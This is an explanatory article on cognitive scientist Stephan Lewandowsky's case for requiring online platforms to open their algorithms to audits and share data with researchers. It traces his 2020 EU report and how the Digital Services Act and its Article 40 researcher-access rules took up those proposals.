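# Stephan Lewandowsky on platform regulation and researcher access to data

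## Why Lewandowsky wants platforms opened to outside scrutiny

Stephan Lewandowsky is a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol who studies how people come to believe false information and what changes their minds. The bibliometric review *Disinformation* lists his 2012 paper on how misinformation spreads through society among the field's highly cited work. He argues that the law should require online platforms to explain their algorithms, submit to independent audits and share their data with researchers.

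A platform here is an online service such as Facebook, YouTube or TikTok that hosts and ranks what its users post. A recommender algorithm is the software that chooses and orders the content each user sees. Most large platforms charge users nothing and make their money from advertising, so their income depends on holding people's attention. Researchers call this business model the attention economy. An algorithm audit is an outside examination of what an algorithm does, using its code, its data or tests of its output. Researcher data access means that researchers independent of a platform can obtain its data, including data on what it showed users. Misinformation is false or misleading content. It becomes disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive.

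### The argument from attention and opacity

Lewandowsky set out his reasoning in *Technology and democracy* (2021), an essay he wrote with Peter Pomerantsev of Johns Hopkins University. Autocrats use the internet, but so do the people who protest against them, so the essay does not treat it as simply bad for democracy. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev worry about how a particular business model interacts with human psychology. They start from the fact that time spent on YouTube or Facebook brings in advertising revenue, which gives a platform a commercial reason to show people whatever keeps them there.

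Negative or awe-inspiring news attracts the most attention, and people prefer to share messages in moral and emotional language. False stories have an advantage because their writers can tailor them to these preferences without regard to the facts. Fake-news headlines are more negative than those of real news and show more disgust and anger.

Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev concede that newspapers exploited the same appetite long before the web. They argue that part of what has changed is the volume of information. The most popular Twitter hashtags stayed popular for 17.5 hours in 2013 and for 11.9 hours in 2016. After Britain's Supreme Court ruled in September 2019 that the government had suspended Parliament unlawfully, Google searches on the subject fell by 93% within five days. They infer that politicians now escape accountability more easily, though a drop in searches does not show that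 voters forgot or forgave the suspension.

The other change is that Facebook records every click on its platform and can use the record to keep refining what each person sees. The authors compare the result to junk food at a supermarket checkout, which satisfies a craving but does the customer no good. In 2021 a Facebook whistle-blower revealed that the company had given particular prominence to content that made people angry, which was disproportionately likely to include misinformation and low-quality news.

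Users might correct for this if they could see it happening, but mostly they cannot. Estimates of the share of people who do not know that Facebook uses personal data to select their feed range from 27% to 62.5%. Platforms, by contrast, have a great deal of information about their users. With 300 Facebook "likes", machine learning can predict someone's personality more accurately than that person's spouse can.

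Political advertising shows why the imbalance matters beyond the individual user. Before the German election of September 2021, the liberal FDP showed Facebook users with "green" interests an advertisement promising more climate protection through a limit on carbon dioxide emissions. It showed frequent travellers one that promised to address climate change without state intervention or restrictions on freedom. Voters who saw one advertisement had little chance of knowing about the other, and rival parties cannot rebut advertisements they do not see.

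Much of the public objects to personalised political advertising. In September and November 2019, Lewandowsky and colleagues surveyed online quota samples of people aged 18 to 65, with 1,065 respondents in Germany, 1,092 in Great Britain and 1,059 in the United States. They weighted the answers to match each population by age, gender and education. Respondents rated the acceptability of various kinds of personalisation on a four-point scale. Personalised political advertising was unacceptable to 61% in both Germany and Great Britain and 51% in the United States, with a margin of error of about three points. Kozyreva, Smillie and Lewandowsky (2023) later presented these figures as highly relevant to policymakers in *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making*.

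Attitudes hardly varied with political leaning. In *Helpful Customization or Furtive Manipulation*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the German results, Lewandowsky said that rules on privacy and personalisation would therefore "meet with broad approval". That is plausible for political advertising, but the researchers did not ask about audits or data access. And 62% of the American respondents approved of personalised news feeds on social media, one of the main things he criticises.

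Outsiders can study an algorithm by reverse engineering, which means inferring its design from its observable behaviour. Researchers have used this method to uncover discriminatory advertising, as well as stereotyped representations of Black Americans in Google's search results. But only the company has the full record of what people saw and what its own experiments showed. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of researchers who were studying how misinformation spreads and how advertisers target users. Facebook said it was protecting privacy, but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, rejected that explanation. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev conclude that Facebook wanted to prevent an examination of how it operates. The regulator's response discredits Facebook's explanation but does not prove theirs. The argument for outside scrutiny depends less on Facebook's motive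 than on its ability to obstruct an inquiry into its own conduct by closing a few accounts.

Their remedy in the essay is fairly modest. Companies could keep their source code secret, but would have to explain the purpose and effects of each adjustment to an algorithm. Regulators would have the right to spot-check how companies analyse and reduce the harmful effects of their designs. Users could learn why an algorithm shows them one thing and not another. Lewandowsky and co-authors had already put more detailed proposals to European lawmakers in 2020.

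### Why he does not rely on training users

Lewandowsky has helped develop a psychological remedy for misinformation called inoculation, or "prebunking", which he, John Cook and Ullrich Ecker described in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017). It works by analogy with a vaccine. People receive a warning that someone may try to mislead them, then see an example of the misleading argument with its refutation, so that they have counterarguments ready when they meet the real thing. Lewandowsky later co-wrote a larger-scale test of the method, *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). In *Disinformation campaigns are undermining democracy. Here's how we can fight back*, he and Cook describe a campaign that showed short videos to 38 million people in Eastern Europe and frequently improved their ability to recognise misleading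 rhetoric about Ukrainian refugees.

Lewandowsky argues for regulation because he thinks the problem starts with the attention economy, not because he thinks training fails. In a 2020 report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, he and his co-authors wrote that the attention economy works by exploiting human behavioural traits, so individuals can do little about it on their own. Someone who has learned to recognise a manipulative video still does not decide what the algorithm plays next and cannot see the advertisements shown to a neighbour. Kozyreva and colleagues treat media literacy as one line of defence among several, not as a substitute for changes to the system.

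They also point out that platforms test training interventions on their users at large scale but rarely publish more than bare percentages about the results, so outsiders cannot judge which ones work.

### How much misinformation people see

The case for scrutiny depends on misinformation doing enough harm to justify legal duties. Kozyreva and colleagues report that most studies put political misinformation at between 0.15% and 6% of people's news diets. Three years later, in *Fractured Reality*, a second report for the Joint Research Centre, Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2026) gave figures of about 1% to 10% for civic and news content, and 10% to 30% for contested topics such as climate, health and the war in Ukraine.

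It would be a mistake to read the higher figures as growth. The 2026 authors drew partly on the same older studies, including the one behind the 0.15%, and the estimates differ mainly because researchers counted different things and divided by different totals. These are some of the estimates that Scharfbillig and colleagues collected:

| What researchers counted | As a share of | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
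| Fake-news websites, United States | The whole media diet, television included | 0.15% |
| Untrustworthy websites, Germany and UK, 2017–2021 | Visits to news websites | Under 1% |
| Untrustworthy websites, France, 2017–2021 | Visits to news websites | 4% |
| Untrustworthy websites, France, 2017–2021 | Engagement on Facebook | 23% |
| False information about climate change | Posts on the subject on Twitter, Reddit and YouTube | 28% |

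The low figures depend on lists of untrustworthy websites. Counts based on these lists miss politicians' false statements, misleading advertisements and slanted articles in respectable newspapers, though they also treat every accurate article on a listed site as misinformation. Lewandowsky regards such counts as a lower bound. In *Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020), he, Anastasia Kozyreva and Ralph Hertwig gave an example from Britain's December 2019 election. Fact-checkers judged that 88% of the Facebook advertisements the Conservative Party posted just before the vote were misleading, against about 7% of Labour's. A count of visits to fake-news sites would not include these advertisements.

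The high figures have a different weakness. A search for posts about climate change measures how much is available on the subject, which may be far more than an average person sees. Engagement is also a poor measure of exposure, because what people like and share in public differs from what they read in private.

The number of times people see a claim also doesn't fully measure its effect on them. On Facebook, anti-vaccination posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false made up 0.3% of vaccine-related views. Posts that were accurate but misleading reached over 20% of US users, and researchers cited by Scharfbillig and colleagues estimated that these did 46 times as much as the flagged posts to make people hesitate about COVID-19 vaccination. This supports Lewandowsky's view that counts of false claims understate the problem. It also makes the problem harder to regulate, since a rule against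 false statements would not cover true stories that mislead.

### What digital media do to democracy

The broadest evidence on political effects comes from *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald et al., 2022), which Lewandowsky wrote with three colleagues. They registered their question and search plan in advance. Their search of two academic databases returned 3,509 articles, of which they kept 474. They added 22 found through earlier reviews, for a total of 496. From these they extracted 354 associations between digital media use and ten kinds of political outcome, and coded each as beneficial or detrimental to democracy.

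Digital media use was associated with more political participation and, less clearly, with more political knowledge and more varied news. It was also associated with lower trust in institutions and with more hate, populism, polarisation and exposure to misinformation. The beneficial associations often appeared in autocracies and emerging democracies, while the detrimental ones were more pronounced in established democracies. Only 24 articles offered causal evidence, from field experiments, natural experiments and statistical designs that imitate them. Their findings mostly agreed with the correlations. In one experiment, exposure to opposing views on Twitter increased polarisation, while in another, two months of news from opposing outlets on Facebook reduced hostility towards political opponents.

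The review is much better evidence on the direction of effects than on their size. The studies' methods differed too widely to calculate an average effect, so the review counts how many studies found harm but doesn't measure how much harm there was. Researchers had registered only 13 of the 354 measurements in advance, and unpublished null results may be missing. "Digital media" also covered everything from internet access to particular platforms, so a finding of lower trust does not by itself show that recommender algorithms are to blame. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also note that platforms select the data they release and researchers cannot check the selection, a problem directly relevant to Lewandowsky's campaign. They conclude that regulation may be necessary to secure access.

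### The sceptics, and what uncertainty justifies

Budak, Nyhan and three colleagues put the opposing case in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, published in *Nature* in June 2024. They argue that average exposure to misinformation is low and that a small fringe, which often seeks it out, accounts for most of that exposure. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 presidential election, but made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites around the same election.

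They also think that, in public debate, people blame algorithms for what users themselves demand. In the most comprehensive experiment they know of, researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. After three months the users' political attitudes had not measurably changed, and the ranked feed showed less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological one. Scharfbillig and colleagues object that the ordinary feed changed during the study to reduce misinformation before the 2020 US election, so the comparison group did not see the usual feed. Yet they also cite an analysis of about 208 million Facebook users and infer, as a rough guide, that the algorithm accounts for about a third of ideological segregation in news and users' own choices for the rest.

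Ecker, Tay and colleagues, including Lewandowsky, reply in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024) that misinformation is not negligible under reasonably inclusive definitions and that it has causal effects on important beliefs and behaviours. In *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (2024), Lewandowsky and co-authors answer sceptics who call it a mere symptom of distrust or inequality. They argue that a symptom can have effects of its own. Distrust, for instance, may make people receptive to false claims, which then deepen the distrust.

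He has another reply that doesn't depend on winning the dispute over numbers. Kozyreva and colleagues borrow an argument from climate change: the more uncertain the estimates of a potential harm, the more attention it may deserve. This works when damage grows faster than its cause, because uncertainty then raises the expected damage and is a reason to act sooner. Suppose damage equals the square of severity. A severity of 2, known for certain, does 4 units of damage. An even chance of 0 or 4 has the same average severity, but the expected damage is 8.

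It is unclear whether misinformation meets those conditions, and Kozyreva and colleagues offer no comparable damage curve for it. A badly designed rule could also reduce the benefits of digital media. The harm to free expression from a rule about what people see is uncertain too, so the same arithmetic applies to it. On its own, the argument from uncertainty is therefore too weak to support permanent rules on how platforms rank content.

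The present evidence does support compulsory access to data, which is itself a form of regulation. Better data would reduce the uncertainty whichever side is right, and secure research facilities can limit the main drawback, the risk to users' privacy. Budak and colleagues also want wider access, because without better data on fringe groups nobody can design effective remedies or hold platforms accountable. Scharfbillig and colleagues would go further and apply a standard of "Minimum Viable Evidence". Under this standard, tests of ways to reduce a suspected harm begin before the harm is fully proven and continue only with monitoring and revision. Limited trials of this kind are defensible on the present evidence if independent researchers get the data, since otherwise only the platform would know whether a trial had worked.

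## What the 2020 report asked of European lawmakers

In October 2020 the Joint Research Centre published *Technology and Democracy*, a report by Lewandowsky and 11 co-authors from psychology, law, network science and other fields. The European Commission was then preparing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, which it proposed that December. In the preface, the authors name the DSA among the measures they hope to inform. Co-author David Garcia predicted in the Complexity Science Hub's *Dealing with social media's influence on democracy* that the report would "directly influence EU law". The report carries a notice that it does not represent the Commission's policy.

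### Four ways to intervene

Lewandowsky and his co-authors see four ways lawmakers can act against misinformation: regulate content directly, make platforms regulate it, make platforms change their design, or help users judge information for themselves.

Lewandowsky and his co-authors most distrust direct regulation. A broad law against disinformation invites censorship, and applying it depends on intent, which outsiders can rarely establish. Someone who invents a false story may post the same words as someone who believes it. Removal also works poorly. In 2020 YouTube and other platforms took down a video that blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on a conspiracy, but copies appeared on other websites, often in the name of free speech, and users shared those copies on Twitter and Facebook.

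Under the second approach, a law could make platforms employ teams to track new kinds of misinformation, work with independent fact-checkers, or keep the amount of misinformation below a threshold. The report's precedent is a 2017 German law that made large social networks set up procedures for complaints about illegal content. Facebook responded with a needlessly cumbersome complaint process and steered users away from it. A threshold would also require someone to decide what counts as misinformation, so many of the objections to direct regulation apply here too.

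Design changes can avoid that decision. In India in 2018, false rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp and contributed to at least 16 mob lynchings, in which 29 people died. WhatsApp then limited how many times a user could forward a message. The authors write that this may have helped to end the killings, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Norway's public broadcaster tried requiring readers to pass a short comprehension quiz before they could comment on an article. Because China's government uses much heavier obstacles of this kind to censor the internet, the authors recommend only small ones.

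Users can also learn habits from professional fact-checkers, such as leaving a website to check what other sources say about it. Warning labels are less dependable. In one study, labels on some false stories made people more likely to believe the stories without labels. The authors prefer to show users where a post came from, who paid to promote it and how it spread. Platforms hold most of that information, so this approach depends on their cooperation. The authors also fear that platforms would use such tools to shift responsibility onto users.

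### What companies would have to disclose

The report therefore includes a list of disclosures, adapted from an index that the Ranking Digital Rights project uses to compare companies' accountability.

| Subject | What a company should disclose |
|---|---|
| Content rules | What users may post and what advertisers may promote, with notice of changes |
| Targeting rules | Which personal characteristics advertisers may use to select an audience, with notice of changes |
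| Inferences | Sensitive traits, such as personality, that it could infer from each user's data |
| Enforcement | How it finds violations, and figures at least twice a year on the content, advertisements and targeting it restricts |
| Ranking | Whether algorithms rank or recommend content, what they optimise and which variables they use |

Users could decide whether these algorithms shape what they see, and could change the variables. Companies would also have to allow independent audits and reverse engineering. The report also suggests that each user receive an annual summary of when a platform sold their data.

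The audits matter because a company's disclosure can be accurate and still conceal a harm. In one study, researchers ran a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and engineering, intended to reach men and women equally. Fewer women saw it, because younger women are a more expensive audience and the algorithm optimised for cheap views. Facebook could have truthfully disclosed that its system kept costs down without revealing that it favoured men. The researchers found the bias by examining who saw the advertisement.

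Disclosure also has technical limits. YouTube's recommender algorithm had about a billion learned parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, and Google changes its search algorithm hundreds of times a year. Users could not tell from a list of variables what they were about to see, and the list would soon be out of date. A statement of what the algorithm optimises would stay accurate for longer and be easier to understand.

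### A regulator modelled on finance

Many of these changes could reduce the time people spend on a platform, so the authors doubt that companies would make them voluntarily. They cite the June 2020 advertising boycott of Facebook over hate speech and misinformation. Facebook announced new measures, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that advertisers as large as Unilever and Coca-Cola would return "soon enough". Experts at a workshop that August also judged self-regulation insufficient, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithms in social media*.

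Lewandowsky and co-authors propose specialised public bodies, with EU oversight and powers in each member state, that could subpoena (legally demand) companies' private data and algorithms. They compare this power with the disclosure rules for companies listed on a stock exchange, which must publish information they might prefer to keep private. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that algorithms are off limits because they are trade secrets, since the law already overrides commercial secrecy when outsiders bear the risk of what a company hides.

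The comparison with financial regulation is less helpful on how the regulator would work. Financial regulators check accounts against agreed standards and in units of money, but no such standard exists for damage to public debate. Stock-market disclosure also makes information public, whereas a subpoena delivers it to an investigator. The authors do not settle how much of the subpoenaed information the new bodies would publish. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev's later concession on secret source code is compatible with this proposal if regulators examine the code in confidence and publish their findings.

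Listed companies pay their own financial auditors, who may hesitate to offend a valuable client. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt identify a similar risk in the Commission's proposals for platforms, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Powerful platforms should be regulated*. They call it capture, meaning that audited companies gain influence over their auditors. Public funding would make auditors less financially dependent on the companies, but they would still need data that the companies cannot select for them.

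### Are rules about ranking censorship?

The 2020 report suggests requiring newsfeeds to include indicators of information quality, the variables behind the ranking, and the weight of each variable. A regulator with power over newsfeeds could influence political debate in a way a financial regulator cannot. The report argues that the requirement would not be censorship, because the law would set criteria for the algorithm without dictating content.

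Their reply works if platforms only display the indicators. A note on how many sources an article cites, or who paid to promote it, adds information without changing the article's ranking. But the authors also want platforms to rank articles partly by quality, alongside their ability to attract attention. Articles with low scores would then reach fewer people, and whoever defined the score would influence which views people saw. A count of cited sources, for example, could favour a think tank's report over a witness's account of police violence.

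Scores based on the text itself are riskier. The authors acknowledge that the software of 2020 could not reliably distinguish fact from opinion or detect irony, and that governments could abuse it for censorship. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to choose the standard for scoring.

Lewandowsky and co-authors could fairly respond that platforms already favour speech that holds attention, but a ranking rule that a government imposes raises a different legal question from one that a company chooses. In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), Daphne Keller of Stanford University examines such laws, mainly under the US Constitution. She concludes that some would be plainly unconstitutional in the United States and would face serious obstacles under human rights law elsewhere. She sees more promise in laws whose aims do not depend on content, such as protecting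 privacy or competition. By that test, disclosure rules and user control over ranking are easier to defend than a compulsory quality score.

The proposals on political advertising are harder to reconcile with the authors' reply. The authors suggest a public archive of all political advertisements and a ban on microtargeting, the use of personal data to aim messages at narrow groups. Neither measure controls what a campaign says. But they also suggest fact-checking every political advertisement and allowing only those that candidates have bought and approved. Taken literally, this last rule would stop a charity or trade union from paying to make a political argument online.

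### The case for compelled data sharing

Platforms can test how a change to the newsfeed affects millions of people without asking for their consent or for approval from an outside ethics committee. Facebook has done this by altering the emotional content of users' feeds, and the effect spread to other people in the network. University researchers need ethical approval for their experiments and cannot run the same tests on a platform without its permission. Companies therefore learn how their designs change behaviour, but the public has no independent way to check those effects.

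The authors are especially concerned about elections, because a small effect on each person can add up across billions of users. In laboratory experiments, mock search results that favoured one candidate shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Detailed warnings about the bias reduced the shift to 14%. These experiments show that a search engine might be able to sway voters, but not that any company has tried to or that the effect would be as large in a real campaign.

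Lewandowsky and his co-authors suggest that a moratorium on platform experiments might be necessary around elections. Enforcement would be difficult because a company can present an experiment as a routine design change, and they accept that regulators would need close oversight to notice one. A complete ban could also prevent a platform from testing a fix for false information about voting when voters needed it. Requiring companies to register experiments in advance and obtain outside approval would address the secrecy with fewer drawbacks.

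Researchers can also lose the access they already have. The authors cite Tracemap, a project to show how posts spread through a social network, as work that a platform can obstruct by cutting off data. They want the law to require platforms to share data with independent research organisations, charities and public bodies, which could then test algorithms for bias.

Lewandowsky and his co-authors also make a historical argument. Archaeologists value ancient pottery for what it reveals about everyday life, and posts on Facebook or TikTok may be the modern equivalent. The authors compare access to this record with the return of cultural property to the societies that lost it. This is a good reason to preserve the data, so that a company cannot erase part of a society's history by deleting its files. It is a weaker reason for immediate access, because the people who wrote the posts are mostly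 still alive and researchers could study an archive later. The need for current data depends on the argument about experiments.

### Privacy and the Cambridge Analytica case

When platforms are compelled to share data, the authors want it anonymised where possible, with strict ethical supervision and protection against abuse by political operatives. Their review of the research shows that anonymity is hard to achieve. The exercise app Strava inadvertently revealed the locations of US military bases by publishing a map of where its users ran and cycled. On Twitter, researchers could predict what someone would write from the posts of eight or nine contacts almost as well as when they also had the person's own posts. Removing names leaves such clues in the data, and a person who agrees to share their data can expose others who have not agreed.

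The case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, shows what can go wrong after data leaves a platform. In its final letter to Parliament on the case, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), traced the company's Facebook data to Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had collected it through an app. The company combined this with large amounts of commercial data, mostly about American voters. Investigators found data stored in personal email accounts and on various servers, with little thought for security. They also found evidence that it had been shared with another company and with staff at two universities. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty.

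Lewandowsky and co-authors mention claims that the firm used microtargeting in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. The ICO found that the firm had no part in the campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. Some of the firm's staff were uneasy about its leaders' public statements about its influence. The case is therefore much stronger evidence of lost control over data than of a manipulated vote.

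This is an awkward precedent for researcher data access because the data passed through a genuine academic. Checking Kogan's credentials would not have excluded him, and ethical approval at the start of a project does not prevent someone from copying files later. A better safeguard is to keep the data in a secure facility, where researchers run their analyses and take away only results that staff have checked. The 2020 report suggests a secure platform for data that users volunteer, but does not work out a similar arrangement for data that companies must provide.

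Companies can also use privacy as an excuse. Facebook justified closing researchers' accounts in 2021 by suggesting that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it. Samuel Levine, the acting head of the commission's consumer protection bureau, told Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. A law that specified who could have access to data, and under what safeguards, would leave less room for such disputes.

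### A social network built for research

The report's policy chapters end with a proposal for studying online behaviour without relying on commercial platforms. The EU would fund a social network that the public and researchers designed together. Participants would know about every experiment, agree to take part and help to evaluate the results. They could test new ways to rank posts or recognise manipulation, and policymakers would see the findings quickly. The report uses CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as its model, and Lewandowsky returned to the comparison in 2026.

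As evidence that people would contribute data, the report cites an EU survey in which 59% of respondents were willing to share some personal information securely to improve public services. The most popular purpose was medical research, at 42%, followed by responding to crises and improving transport. None of these involves sharing a social media history. Recruitment may also be difficult, since only 2% to 4% of the people invited to Finnish experiments with online political discussion took part. Such volunteers may differ from ordinary users, and a network without advertising would not reproduce the pressures that shape Facebook or YouTube. Researchers could use it to test whether a different design works better, but they would still need the companies' data to find out what existing platforms do.

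## The disinformation code and the Digital Services Act, 2022 to 2026

The EU first sought the platforms' cooperation through the Code of Practice on Disinformation, begun in 2018, a list of commitments that platforms and other organisations can choose to sign. The strengthened version of 2022 had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 measures for carrying them out. Lewandowsky assessed it in his 2023 paper with Anastasia Kozyreva and Laura Smillie.

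### What the platforms signed

Kozyreva and colleagues examined 29 of the commitments, leaving out those on fact-checkers and on running the Code. For each, they gave relevant findings from cognitive science and listed which very large services had signed it. Commitment 22, for example, asks services to show users how trustworthy a source is. The researchers note that most users, unlike professional fact-checkers, judge a website by the site itself, which often misleads them.

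The paper lists no psychological finding for seven of the 29 commitments. Two of these would make recommender algorithms transparent and keep a full record of political advertisements. Experiments can show whether a label changes what people believe, but the case for opening an algorithm to inspection is mainly about accountability. Research in Lewandowsky's own field therefore supports tools for users more directly than it supports some of the transparency he wants from companies.

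Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Bing, TikTok and Twitter signed commitments 26 to 28, on giving researchers data and cooperating with them, although Google Search left out one measure. WhatsApp and Messenger did not sign them. Only Microsoft's Bing and LinkedIn signed commitment 20, on tools for checking where content came from and whether it is authentic.

No service signed commitment 22 in full, but Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and Twitter accepted all but one of its measures. None signed commitment 29, on conducting research into disinformation. The stated reason is that they are not research organisations, so not signing is weak evidence that they opposed research.

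Signatories published their first six-monthly reports in February 2023. Kozyreva and colleagues found the quality uneven, particularly among the platforms, and wanted better measures of the Code's impact. They also complained that platforms' internal studies were opaque and that many large platforms gave researchers inadequate access to data. Their source for the second complaint is from 2020, so it cannot be evidence that companies broke promises they made in 2022.

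In 2023, Twitter, now X, withdrew free academic access to its API, the interface through which researchers' software collects data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Both companies had signed the commitments on data access. A company can honour such a commitment through another tool, but researchers who had built their work on the API or CrowdTangle had no say in these decisions.

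In 2025 the Code became a code of conduct under the DSA. Signing is still voluntary, but the DSA's mandatory yearly audits now cover the commitments a very large platform has signed. A platform can still avoid an audit on a commitment by not signing it.

### What the DSA took up from the 2020 proposals

The DSA, which the EU adopted in October 2022, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess and reduce the systemic risks that their design, algorithms and users create, including risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Their other main duties include undergoing independent audits, giving researchers access to data and explaining their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

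Lewandowsky and co-authors had asked for many of these things in 2020, though the law did not adopt all their proposals.

| Proposal in 2020 | What the DSA requires |
|---|---|
| Regulators can demand companies' data and algorithms | Enacted: the largest services must provide data and explain their algorithms |
| Independent audits | Enacted: yearly, at the company's expense |
| A public archive of political advertisements | Enacted more broadly: the largest services must publish data on all advertising |
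| Data for research organisations, charities and public bodies | Weakened: only for research on systemic risks, and non-public data only for researchers at research organisations |
| Users can change the variables that rank their feed | Weakened: users must have one option that does not rely on profiling them |
| A ban on microtargeted political advertising | Weakened: platforms may not target advertisements by profiling people with sensitive data, such as their political opinions |
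| Ranking partly by information quality | Omitted |
| Limits on platforms' experiments around elections | Omitted, though researchers can request the results of experiments |

Many researchers had lobbied for data access, so the overlap does not show that the 2020 report influenced the law. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS acknowledged this lobbying.

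Some of the enacted duties are also weaker in practice than they appear in the table. Companies publish their risk assessments and audit reports, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as legalistic, long and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built an AI tool to help people search the documents. Companies also pay for their own audits, so the risk of capture that critics saw in the Commission's original proposal remains.

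In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed how platforms should offer a feed without profiling. Under its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), platforms should present feeds with and without profiling equally, not nudge users towards profiling, and stop collecting data to profile users who have turned it off. This gives users a real choice, but much less control than the 2020 report recommended. Someone who turns off profiling still cannot tell the platform to give less weight to posts that provoke anger.

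### How Article 40 works

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data. One, under paragraph 12, is to apply directly to the platform for data that is already public on its service, such as posts and comments. University researchers and non-profit organisations can both apply, but they must study systemic risks in the EU, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure.

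For non-public data, researchers need approval from a national regulator under paragraph 4. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure:

1. The researchers apply through an EU website. They must belong to a research organisation, explain why they need the data for their study and promise to publish the results free of charge.
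2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides, normally within 80 working days. For most of the largest platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. If the regulator approves, the applicants become vetted researchers for that project. The regulator sends the platform a request that sets a deadline and the conditions of access, which may include a secure facility.
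4. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to decide.
5. A platform that disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.

The delegated act lists examples of data researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. Access to these results addresses one of Lewandowsky's main complaints, that only companies learn from their experiments on the public.

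Suppose researchers want to know whether a platform's ranking increases exposure to false posts about an election. They collect the public posts on the subject under paragraph 12, have fact-checkers judge a random sample, and estimate that 4% of the posts are false. This figure measures what people posted, but the platform may have shown some of those posts to nobody.

The researchers therefore request viewing records under paragraph 4. Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, list such exposure logs among the non-public data that vetted researchers can request. If the logs showed 10 million views of election posts, including 800,000 views of false ones, false posts would account for 8% of views, twice their share of all election posts.

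Ranking may still not be the cause, because people may follow accounts that often post falsehoods. To separate the two, the researchers need to know whom each user follows and when each user logged in, so that they can estimate what a newest-first feed would have shown. If the estimate is 7%, ranking added one percentage point, and the other three came from the accounts people followed and the times they looked. An A/B test in which the company randomly gave some users a different ranking would be better evidence, because it would also capture how people change their behaviour when the feed changes. Public data alone could not settle the question, even on a platform that displays view counts, because view totals do not show who saw a post or what else they could have seen.

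### When access depends on the company's permission

Researchers studied a similar question with Meta's cooperation in the newest-first feed experiment during the 2020 US election. Scharfbillig and colleagues pointed out that Meta changed the ordinary ranked feed during the study to reduce misinformation, which weakened the experiment.

Suppose, for example, that the ranked feed normally shows people 10 false posts per thousand and the newest-first feed shows 8. If temporary measures cut the ranked feed's figure to 6, ranking will appear to reduce exposure in the experiment, although it normally increases it. The experiment is still a fair comparison of the two feeds during those months, but it cannot show what the ranked feed does when the measures are not in force.

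Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, since the company can change the treatment for the whole comparison group. Researchers need a dated record of ranking changes, which the company holds. Under the delegated act, vetted researchers can ask for records of changes to moderation systems, and platforms must supply the documentation needed to understand the data they provide. A researcher in a similar dispute could use both provisions to argue for a full history of the ranking.

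Cooperation with Meta also let researchers run experiments that changed people's feeds. Article 40 entitles them only to data, including the results of a company's own experiments. If a platform has never tested a newest-first feed, researchers still need its agreement to run the test. Company permission is therefore useful for new experiments but a poor basis for holding the company to account, because the company decides which questions researchers can ask and can end the arrangement.

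### The first year of vetted access

The delegated act took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the law firm RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). A team from two Dutch universities applied the day before, when the website opened. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including internal moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported. The Irish regulator refused the request in February 2026.

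Two members of the team, Goanta and Iamnitchi, describe the refusal in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The application failed on five of seven conditions, including data security and the justification for the data requested. Although the researchers worked full time at universities, they could not prove that they qualified as researchers because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They had expected Dutch law to apply because they had applied through the Dutch regulator, but they learned that the Dutch regulator's assessment was only an opinion. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and recommend that applicants involve their universities' lawyers and security staff from the start.

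By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Around the same time, a Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In September, Weller said that regulators still had not approved any applications. That is a poor result after almost a year, although the first applicants were testing the procedure before regulators had published much of their guidance on it.

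Public data has been easier to obtain, but platforms' decisions are inconsistent. The DSA 40 Collaboratory, a German project that tracks requests, had registered 46 applications by April 2026, according to the Global Disinformation Index (2026). Of the 34 with a decision, 20 had succeeded and 14 failed. Regulators had approved no vetted requests, so the successes must concern public data. Researchers report their own cases to the project, so the figures may not represent all applications.

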